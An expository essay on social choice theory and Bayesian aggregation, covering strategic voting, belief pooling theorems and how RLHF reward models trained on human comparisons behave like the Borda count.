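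The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but voters may not find them easily. Our ten cab voters need to know roughly how everyone else will vote. Grossi notes that under the Borda count, a voter with no such information can't find a false ballot that is sometimes better than an honest one and never worse. For the single transferable vote, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard even with full information. But opinion polls supply much of the information, and NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so manipulation may still be easy in an actual election.

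### Drawing one voter at random

Rules that use chance have slightly more freedom. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules of two simple types: those in which only a single voter can affect the result, and those in which only two alternatives, fixed in advance, can win.

Random dictatorship, the main example of a strategyproof method, draws one voter at random and adopts her first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and she then gets the alternative she ranked first, so she has no reason to lie. If voters rank the alternatives without ties, this is the only strategyproof method that never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of it keeps both properties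 once voters can be indifferent between alternatives.

Random dictatorship keeps votes honest by ignoring all but one of them, chosen at random. The result is therefore only as reliable as one voter's judgement, however many people vote, and a group that wants the truth loses the gain in accuracy that the Condorcet jury theorem predicts for larger groups.

### When everyone wants the right answer

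In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that honest voting may not be rational even when all the voters share a goal. A vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split, so a rational voter should ask what she would believe if they were, since the split can itself be evidence about which option is better.

Suppose three inspectors vote by majority on whether a bridge is safe. Before any tests, the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each inspector runs her own test, which passes a safe bridge 90 per cent of the time but fails an unsafe one only 60 per cent of the time. On that evidence alone, an inspector whose test passes the bridge should think it is 69 per cent likely to be safe.

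If the other two inspectors vote according to their tests, her vote matters only when one of their tests passed the bridge and the other failed it. Her own test passed it, so there are then two passes and one fail. The probability of these results is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the bridge is safe and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if it isn't. The bridge is then 54 per cent likely to be unsafe, so she should vote "unsafe" despite her own test. With eleven inspectors, a five–five split among the others would make the odds about 60 to 1 that the bridge is unsafe, even counting her own pass. But if everyone reasons this way and votes "unsafe", the votes contain no information about the tests.

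The problem here is majority rule. A Bayesian estimator that knew how accurate the tests were would declare the bridge unsafe if even one of the three failed it. This rule is right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for an honest majority vote, and it makes honesty rational. An inspector's report changes the verdict only if both other tests passed the bridge. In that case the bridge is probably safe if her test passed it too and probably unsafe if it didn't, so she has no reason to misreport. Laslier and Weibull (2006) prove in *Committee decisions* that honest reporting is an equilibrium under the best voting rule, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only her own vote, if the members have similar enough prior beliefs and views about the seriousness of mistakes.

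This advantage of the Bayesian approach is fragile. Suppose one inspector thinks that wrongly closing the bridge would be a quarter worse than wrongly leaving it open. When both other tests pass and hers fails, the odds that the bridge is unsafe are only 1.19 to 1, too low for her to want it closed, so she would hide her result. Discussion beforehand may not help. Laslier and Weibull find that members with extreme views may also conceal what they know in a preliminary straw vote.

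A Bayesian group should also ask for each juror's evidence and apply the prior once, instead of asking for verdicts that already include the prior. In *Jury Voting Example*, three jurors who vote by majority have a reason to follow their own evidence only if it is at least as accurate as their shared prior is strong. If the prior probability of guilt is 70 per cent and each juror's evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, a juror whose evidence points to innocence should still think the defendant 61 per cent likely to be guilty. All three would then vote to convict whatever they had seen.

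A mild preference for honesty can also prevent strategic voting. In a large committee, a member's vote is so unlikely to decide the result that even a slight dislike of voting against her own judgement outweighs any expected gain from voting strategically. Laslier and Weibull show that honest voting is then the only equilibrium. They get the same result from a slightly randomised majority rule, whose chance of error still falls towards zero as the committee grows. Both remedies require members to agree about which decision is right in each state of the world, so neither would stop the ten cab voters from voting strategically if they want different policies.

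### Putting strategy into the likelihood

A Bayesian might try to model the lying. If the group suspects that the ten acb ballots come from cab voters, it can count them as cab, and b wins again. But it would then misread anyone who sincerely ranked the options acb. The ten voters could also have reported abc instead. Three such reports are again enough to change the Kemeny winner to a, and the group couldn't tell them from the 23 honest abc ballots.

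How people vote depends on the rule, and the rule depends on the group's model of how people vote, so the group needs a model that stays accurate after voters learn it. The bridge inspectors have one because they share a goal. When people want different things, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the resulting rule, no matter how sophisticated its likelihood is.

### Rewarding honest reports

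Another approach is to pay people to answer honestly even though nobody can check their answers. In peer prediction, each person's payment depends on how well her report predicts someone else's. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks people to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 inspectors test a bridge, but their tests now fail an unsafe bridge only 40 per cent of the time and a safe one 5 per cent of the time. If the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, an inspector whose test failed it expects 36 per cent of the tests to fail it, while an inspector whose test passed it expects 19 per cent. Each therefore thinks her own result is more common than the average inspector will predict, so an honest report gives her the best expected score.

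The predictions are also useful evidence. If the bridge is unsafe, about 40 inspectors report a fail, but the average prediction is about 26. This makes "unsafe" the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct even though 60 inspectors reported a pass. The group gets this result without knowing how accurate the tests are, so the method can replace part of the likelihood. However, the inspectors must understand the tests well enough to make sensible predictions.

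Payments are harder to use in an election. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) rules out these methods for voting partly because voters receive no money. Even if they were paid, a cab voter who cares more about crime policy than about the payment would still lie. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) describes a mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Biaoshuai Tao that combines the surprisingly popular answer with the median voter theorem. The mechanism gives voters a reason to reveal their information and, with high probability, reaches the decision that a fully informed majority would make.

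### Medians in place of means

When people report numbers, the choice of error model affects how much someone can gain by lying. Suppose five people say what percentage of a crime budget should go to training, and their honest answers are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The mean and the median are both 40. If the person who wants 60 reports 100, the mean rises to 48 but the median stays at 40. She could change the median only by reporting less than 40, which would move it further from 60. The median is therefore strategyproof if everyone likes a result less the further it is from their ideal.

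This protection has two drawbacks. If the reports are honest and their errors are Gaussian, a large group needs about 57 per cent more people for the median to be as precise as the mean. The median also does not reflect how much people have at stake. In the earlier vote on proposal A, where 60 people gain 1 and 40 lose 2, the mean report is −0.2 but the median is 1, so the median rule would adopt A even though it lowers total welfare.

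### Labellers who manipulate training data

AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on human comparisons, because labellers may want to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers, one who cares only about warmth and one who cares only about accuracy. Response a scores ½ on both qualities, while response b scores ¾ on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both labellers are honest, response a wins with a total value of 1 against ¾ for b.

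Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes warmth. Her false weight on accuracy cancels the second labeller's real one, so b wins by ¾ to ½. The first labeller gains ¼, but the second loses ½. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in bad cases one strategic labeller can make the trained system almost worthless to the group.

They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method with k labellers can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. As a compromise, they estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median weight for each quality. Because the estimates are uncertain, they consider a range of plausible medians and choose the system that does best in the worst case.

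A labeller's gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The system's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second unless each labeller also makes many more comparisons.

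These guarantees assume that a developer can adjust each quality independently, which is doubtful if making a response warmer tends to make it less accurate. They also assume that the median of people's values approaches the mean as more labellers join. In a population divided like the one voting on proposal A, the median and mean would stay apart however many people took part.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer already has everyone's reported values and ask how to combine them. They describe a system by its impact, the average amount of each quality that its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight she gives that quality. A method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite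 impact from a menu that her own report can't change.

One such method takes a separate vote on each question the system will face. Exaggeration has no effect because the vote counts only which response each person prefers. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a developer can build it into a single model that answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. With the two labellers above, the model would give each response half the time, for an average total of 0.875. That is less than the 1 possible with honest reports, but more than the 0.75 left after the manipulation.

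Random dictatorship can lose much more welfare in the worst case. If 99 people would gain 1 from a choice and one person would lose 1,000, the model would make that choice 99 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues found nothing so extreme in four datasets, one of which covered 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, though it left some people in the chatbot dataset worse off than random choices would have. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, but the system would then depend on how much people say they would lose, so they would again have a reason to exaggerate.

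## Groups that differ in beliefs as well as values

A person's choice between risky options depends on what she thinks will happen as well as what she wants, so two people can vote the same way for opposite reasons. Dietrich gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union of states. Some want more contact with the wider world and others want isolation, and each group expects leaving to bring what it wants.

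Suppose 60 citizens vote to leave, 30 for each reason. If each voter had an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the odds that leaving is the right decision would be 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion to 1. Yet at least half of these voters are wrong about what leaving will do. A group could try to avoid this mistake by combining its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one utility function. It could then maximise expected utility like a single Bayesian agent. Whether it can do this and still respect its members' preferences depends on how much their beliefs differ.

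### Harsanyi's theorem

When everyone agrees on the probabilities, the answer is yes. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices between lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility must then have the form

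u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the members' utilities, and the weights a₁, a₂ and the constant b are fixed numbers.

An example shows why formulas other than a weighted sum fail. Suppose outcome x is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and z is worth ½ to each. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, because each expects ½ either way. A group that multiplied their utilities would value z at ¼ but both x and y at 0, so it would prefer z to the coin toss even though neither member does. A weighted sum never creates this conflict, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

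Harsanyi saw the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Critics reply that the utilities describing someone's choices between lotteries may not measure her well-being. The theorem also does not determine the weights, or the comparison between Ann's units and Bob's that the weights imply. The weights can even be zero or negative unless the group has to follow its members' unanimous preferences as well as their unanimous indifference.

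In Harsanyi's set-up, all members of the group face the same lotteries. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that this lets people differ in what they want but not in what they expect. Many political disagreements are about what to expect, since most people want peace and prosperity but disagree about how to get them.

### Two duellists who agree

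Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two men deciding whether to fight a duel. In a version with simpler numbers, each man values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and each believes he has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from the duel, so both want to fight.

Suppose that the group weights both men equally and gives the first man a probability p of winning. If he wins, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and if he loses, it is −2 + 1 = −1. The expected total is therefore −1 for every value of p, so the group rejects a duel that both men want. Mongin called agreement like theirs spurious unanimity, because the men disagree about both who will win and who should win, and the two disagreements cancel out.

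The group could endorse the duel only by favouring one of the men. If it gives the first man a share w of the weight, his victory is worth 3w − 2 to the group and his defeat is worth 1 − 3w. When w is between one-third and two-thirds, neither value is positive, so no belief about who will win would justify the duel. With w = 0.8, the group would also have to side with the first man in its beliefs, because it would want the duel only if it thought he had more than a 78 per cent chance of winning.

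The same conflict arises in many settings besides duels. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member.

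Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result by examining one fixed set of members' preferences instead of a rule for every possible group. If the members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough, the only group preferences that maximise expected utility and respect unanimous preferences are those of a dictator. If the group must also prefer one option to another whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, even a dictatorship fails, because the group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if other members have a preference. The discussion-paper version, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), makes exceptions for members with identical utilities or identical probabilities.

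The difficulty remains even without assuming expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, examined a much wider class of rules for choosing under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation was still impossible unless everyone, including the group's decision-maker, maximised expected utility with the same beliefs.

### Deciding which agreements should bind the group

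Most responses to these theorems weaken the requirement that a group follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options whose outcomes depend on events whose probabilities all members agree on. The two duellists disagree about who will win, so their agreement to fight no longer binds the group. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for the group to approve the duel, not that the duel should not happen.

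This restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The condition is about shared beliefs, but it also determines how to combine conflicting ones. The proof begins with an event to which every member gives a probability of one-half. Each member is then indifferent between "x if the event happens, y if not" and "y if the event happens, x if not". The group has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one-half. Gilboa and colleagues show that a group that does this for every such event must use a weighted average of its members' probabilities for all other events.

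*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a related condition, under which a unanimous preference counts only if there is some probability that would lead every member to that preference if they all held it. The first duellist wants to fight only if his chance of winning is more than two-thirds, and the second only if that chance is less than one-third. No single probability satisfies both, so their shared preference for the duel doesn't count.

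Both conditions can still mislead a group whose members know different things. Suppose a hiker is lost in the north valley, in the south valley or on a ridge. Ann has searched the north valley and found nobody, so she gives the south valley a probability of 75 per cent and the ridge 25 per cent. Bob has searched the south valley and found nobody, so he gives the north valley 75 per cent and the ridge 25 per cent. They agree there is a 75 per cent chance that the hiker is in one of the valleys, and both want to send the helicopter to the valleys, but their searches together show that he is on the ridge.

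In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use a similar example against the restricted condition. Their own condition relies on events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. Suppose Ann expects a temperature of about 10 degrees tomorrow and Bob expects about 20. They would bet differently on whether it will exceed 15, but both should see about a one in ten chance of a 7 in the third decimal place. Their probabilities get closer together for digits further along. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it turns.

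If all members prefer one gamble of this kind to another, Pivato and Tchouante require only that the group does not prefer the opposite. They prove that this suffices to make the group's utility a weighted sum, provided all members rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way. Private information does not undermine the condition. For example, a weather forecast may change Ann's view of tomorrow's temperature, but it hardly affects her view of the later digits.

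Pivato and Tchouante's condition puts no restriction on the group's beliefs, which they consider an advantage. They see no reason for one theorem to settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical question, and what to believe, which is a factual one. For beliefs they offer a separate condition, which covers gambles with only two possible outcomes that all members rank in the same order. Under it, the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities. However, "found" and "not found" are two such outcomes, so a group that met this second condition would still send the helicopter to the valleys.

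Some people and groups cannot reduce their uncertainty to one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets each member hold a set of probabilities and the group hold another. Its new condition applies to every way of picking one probability from each member's set, and requires the group's set to contain some weighted average of those picks. Suppose Ann and Bob both consider any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 possible. If 0.3 is picked from both sets, the only average is 0.3, and the same holds for every other value in the range, so the group has to keep all of them and can't become more certain than its members merely by combining their views.

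A group can apply Pivato and Tchouante's condition about later digits without knowing exactly what its members believe. The restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues requires the group to know its members' probabilities, which their choices alone may not reveal. Suppose a farmer would give up as much as £4 in a year with normal rain to receive £1 in a drought. She may think a drought has an 80 per cent chance and value money equally in both cases, or she may think the chance is 50 per cent and value money four times as much in a drought. Any number of similar bets would fit both explanations equally well.

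Partly for this reason, the economist Yves Sprumont keeps the full requirement that the group follow unanimous preferences and drops the idea that it should behave like a rational individual. Such a group would approve the duel. Its choices no longer maximise expected utility, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) explain in an earlier version of their paper.

### Averaging beliefs or multiplying them

Two standard methods combine the members' probabilities into beliefs for the group. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability to the power of her weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all possible states add up to one.

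The two methods differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a policy will cut crime, and Bob thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. A trial then produces a result that is nine times as likely if the policy works. With equal weights:

| Method | Group's belief before the trial | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
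| Geometric | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the group pools first, both methods start at odds of 1:1, and the trial raises these to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. If the members update first, Ann's odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1 and Bob's from 1:4 to 9:4. Their new probabilities are 0.97 and 0.69, which average 0.83. Geometric pooling multiplies the square roots of their odds, √36 × √2.25 = 9, which gives 0.90 again. In general, evidence that multiplies every member's odds by 9 also multiplies the geometrically pooled odds by 9, because the weights add up to one.

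The gap between 0.90 and 0.83 can cost the linear group money. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if the policy works. Before the trial, the group would agree to buy the ticket for 89p if the result is favourable, since it would then expect the ticket to be worth 90p. If the result is favourable, the members update and average their beliefs again. The group now values the ticket at 83p and would sell it back for 84p, losing 5p whether or not the policy works. Dietrich also warns that someone could manipulate such a group by delaying information until after the group has pooled its beliefs.

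His own version of the duel shows the same problem affecting a decision. Here the first man values winning at 1 and dying at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and does not mind dying, which he values at 0. There are three possible states: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then both learn that nobody has a better weapon. The group's expected utility from the duel, compared with 0 for not fighting, is:

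| Method | Before the news | After the news, from the members' new beliefs | After the news, from the group's own old beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric beliefs | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The linear group's old beliefs imply that it should approve the duel after this news, but its new beliefs lead it to refuse. The geometric group follows its own plan and narrowly approves.

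### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich proves that only geometric pooling has this advantage. His theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and adds three conditions. When everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences must be its old ones updated by Bayes' rule. When all members have identical beliefs, the group must be indifferent between any two options if every member is. Small changes in the members' preferences must not cause sudden jumps in the group's. For members whose values stay fixed, a method meets these conditions if and only if it combines their utilities by a weighted sum and their beliefs by geometric pooling.

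The first half follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies when everyone has the same beliefs. Learning changes people's beliefs but not their values, so under Bayes' rule the group's utility function can't depend on its members' beliefs. The group can therefore work out its utility function as though everyone had the same beliefs.

The argument for geometric beliefs uses odds. Suppose everyone learns that the truth is either state r or state s. Each member's beliefs then reduce to her odds between r and s, so the group's odds between them can depend only on the members' odds. With a third state, t, anyone's odds of r against t are her odds of r against s multiplied by her odds of s against t. The group's odds must multiply in the same way. The only continuous formulas that preserve this multiplication raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must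 add up to one, because otherwise a group whose members all put the odds at 4 to 1 would have different odds.

The proof needs at least three states. With only two, learning an event either gives people no information or identifies the true state, so the condition about learning can't distinguish linear from geometric pooling. The theorem also requires at least one state that no member has ruled out. Ann and Bob meet this requirement in the case of the hiker, since both allow that he is on the ridge. Geometric pooling then gives the right answer, that he is on the ridge, because the group keeps Ann's zero for the north valley and Bob's for the south valley. Linear pooling keeps the chance that he is in a valley at 75 per cent.

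But geometric pooling can also change a probability that everyone has good reasons to agree on. Suppose a bridge may fail because of rust, fail because of poor design, or not fail at all. Ann's probabilities for these are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and Bob's are 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Both give the bridge a 20 per cent chance of surviving, but the geometric pool gives it 22 per cent. If the group merged rust and poor design into a single state, "fails", the geometric pool would also give 20 per cent. Linear pooling gives 20 per cent however the group divides the possibilities.

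Dietrich accepts this as the main argument for linear pooling, but thinks it is weaker than it looks, because people often change their probabilities when someone draws their attention to new distinctions. The group's beliefs would therefore shift in practice under either method. He also conjectures that no reasonable method can satisfy his conditions as well as the restricted unanimity condition of Gilboa and colleagues, unless the group takes its beliefs from one member.

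### Weights and shared information

Dietrich's theorem, like Harsanyi's, leaves open how much weight each member's values should have. It also leaves open the weights on beliefs, which can be zero for a given member. The weights may depend on people's values but not on their beliefs, so the group can't reduce someone's influence because her probabilities look extreme.

It is also hard to tell how much evidence lies behind the members' beliefs. Suppose that Ann and Bob start with even odds that a policy works and report only their final probabilities. Each favourable report they read is nine times as likely if the policy works. The correct odds depend on whether they read the same report:

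| What they have read | Correct odds | Weights of ½ each | Weights of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the same report | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Each read a separate, independent report | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Only Ann read a report | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Weights of 1 count a shared report twice. Weights of ½ avoid this but discard half the strength of independent evidence. No fixed weights can be right in all three cases, because Ann and Bob report the same probabilities in the first two.

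In principle, the group can solve this by including the contents of the reports in the possible states. Ann then rules out every state in which her report differs from the one she read, and Bob does the same for his. Geometric pooling with positive weights rules out all these states for the group, as it did with the two valleys, and produces the correct odds in each row. But Ann and Bob must each assign a probability to every combination of reports they might have read.

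The difference is very large in a big electorate. In the earlier 60–40 vote for A, where voters were independent and each was right 60 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of A were about 3,300 to 1. If those voters reported only their probabilities for A, 0.6 or 0.4, geometric pooling with equal weights would give A a probability of 52 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the votes, as Millidge's simplest likelihood does, gives the right answer here, but not when voters have copied one another.

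Geometric pooling with weights that add up to one best suits people who have seen the same evidence but started with different priors. Dietrich mentions statisticians who work on the same data and need a compromise prior. They get the same answer whether they pool their priors before the analysis or their posteriors after it. Other groups can come closer to having the same evidence by sharing what they have seen before pooling their beliefs, as Ann and Bob could by telling each other which valley they had searched.

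## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A small group can share its evidence before pooling its beliefs, but AI developers rarely have that option because they combine the judgements of thousands of people who never meet. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the primary strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to align language models. RLHF fits a statistical model to votes, so it is already a form of aggregation by inference, although its designers had a single set of preferences in mind.

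### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to write text but not what people want from it. For any prompt, the base model gives each possible response some probability. People then see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, r, which gives every response a score. The fit uses maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model,

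P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the earlier Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of a strength.

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well but stay close to what the base model would write. If π is the trained model's distribution over responses, training tries to maximise

(average of r under π) − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π_base)

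Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how much the scores count against the penalty for leaving the base model. The best possible π is

π*(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into a constant minus (1/β) · D(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

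Suppose that a, b and c are three answers to a question about how to cut crime, and that Condorcet's 60 voters supplied all 180 comparisons. The best-fitting scores are −0.04 for a, 0.20 for b and −0.16 for c. The trained model then depends on β and on the base model:

| Base model's probabilities for a, b and c | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 32%, 40%, 28% | 8%, 90%, 2% |
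| 80%, 10%, 10% | 79%, 13%, 9% | 40%, 59%, 2% |

### How far the result is a posterior

The formula for π* multiplies a set of probabilities by a factor and rescales the result, as Bayes' rule does. Korbak and colleagues (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula is exactly a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, and the evidence is the supposition that the response is good, which has a likelihood proportional to e^(βr). The penalty keeps the prior in the calculation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) goes further and describes this kind of training as "essentially a Bayesian inference problem". This training is also the same optimisation as Millidge's, with the base model in place of his posterior and the reward in place of his constraint.

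But this posterior is about which text to write, not about what people value. The reward model has already reduced the votes to one score per response, without recording how uncertain each score is. If 600 people had voted in the same proportions, the scores and the trained model would be the same, whereas a real posterior over what people value would be much narrower.

Under Conitzer and Sandholm's error model for the Borda count, the 60 votes favour b over a by 2,048 to 1. The trained model reaches similar odds only if β is about 31. With 600 votes, β would have to be about 310, but nothing in the method makes β depend on the amount of evidence. A developer who sets β to 10 in effect treats the 60 voters as if there were only 19.

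The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The reward model puts b first, as the Borda count does. To see why this always happens, suppose that every response has its own freely adjustable score and that people compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, a small change in any one score leaves the likelihood unchanged. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means that for every response x,

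Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ (share of people who prefer x to y), summed over the other responses y

So the model's predictions can be wrong for individual pairs, but its average predicted win rate for each response must match the votes. In the 60 votes, b wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with a and 70 per cent of those with c, an average of 57.5 per cent. The fitted model predicts 56.1 and 58.9 per cent, which also average 57.5.

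The right-hand side is the Borda score divided by the number of voters. If we also count each response as tying with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every x. One response therefore has a higher r(x) than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

The theorem makes RLHF easier to judge, because two centuries of argument about the Borda count apply to it. The method favours responses that do fairly well against all the alternatives over responses with strong but narrower support. Its supporters would call the favoured responses compromises, while its critics complain that it rewards blandness.

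### What a narrow majority tells the reward model

The 33–27 majority for a over b is a 55–45 split. If the developer had collected only those comparisons, a would have scored higher than b by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the general formula, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response.

The reward gap between a and b is 0.20 if everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards a. It is also 0.20 if 55 per cent firmly want a and 45 per cent firmly want b, because anonymous single comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. With β = 10 and a base model that favours neither response, the trained model gives a 88 per cent of the time. This does little harm if people are nearly indifferent, but if they are divided, 45 per cent of them usually get the answer they reject. Halpern and colleagues call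 this narrowing, in which stronger optimisation amplifies majority views, "preference collapse".

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice because they assume the minority labels are noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, under which the reward model ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, and a 51–49 win counts as much as a unanimous one. In the 60-vote election, each of the three answers wins one contest and loses one, so their scores are equal and the trained model is identical to the base model, however large β is.

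If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the best-fitting gaps between scores grow without limit unless the developer penalises large scores. An and colleagues designed one loss function that includes such a penalty and approximates Copeland's rule, and another that approximates the Kemeny rule. Their experiments used synthetic data, but they show that a developer can choose a voting rule by changing one line of the training objective.

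### Several wordings of the same answer

The Borda theorem assumes a fixed list of responses. In practice, a language model generates the list, and it often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose that it writes a in four ways that voters regard as equally good. The average win rates become:

| Responses compared | Each wording of a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of a | 48.3% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
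| Four wordings of a | 49.3% | 50.0% | 52.7% |

Answer c moves from last place to first, although nobody has changed their mind. It beats answer a head to head, so every extra wording of a gives c another win. Conitzer and colleagues say the Borda count "badly violates" independence of clones, the requirement that adding a near-copy of one alternative should not change whether another wins. They consider this requirement especially relevant to chatbots, whose candidate responses may often be very similar.

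Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. A program picks points at random from the space of possible responses and assigns each point to the nearest response on the list. A response's weight is its share of the points. Four nearly identical responses therefore share roughly the weight that one would have had, and adding a fifth hardly changes the scores. The developer still has to decide what "nearest" means, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" are close in wording but have opposite meanings.

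### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

If a reward model could set each response's score independently, a response that everyone prefers to another would always get the higher score, because it would have the higher Borda count. But a real reward model must also score text that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text. As a result, even a response that everyone prefers to another may not get the higher score.

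In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In their example, with invented names for the features, two-thirds of raters like formality and detail equally. The rest dislike formality and don't care about detail.

| Response | Formality | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the responses a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. Because the rankings are opposites, the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with a gap of about 0.47 between a and b and between b and c. Responses a and b differ only by one unit of formality, so the weight on formality must be about 0.47. Responses b and c differ by one unit of each feature but have the same gap, so the weight on detail must be zero.

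Now suppose we add a slightly altered copy of each response. If the changes are small enough, the weights hardly change. Suppose the copy of c is a little less formal than c and more detailed by a larger amount. The larger group prefers the copy because it gains more in detail than it loses in formality, and the smaller group prefers it because it is less formal. But the reward model's score depends almost entirely on formality, so the copy scores lower than c.

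Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to disagreement between raters, which keeps the weights small, so that fitting them favors the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences. The paper also shows that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters. Its examples use more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, from eight for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

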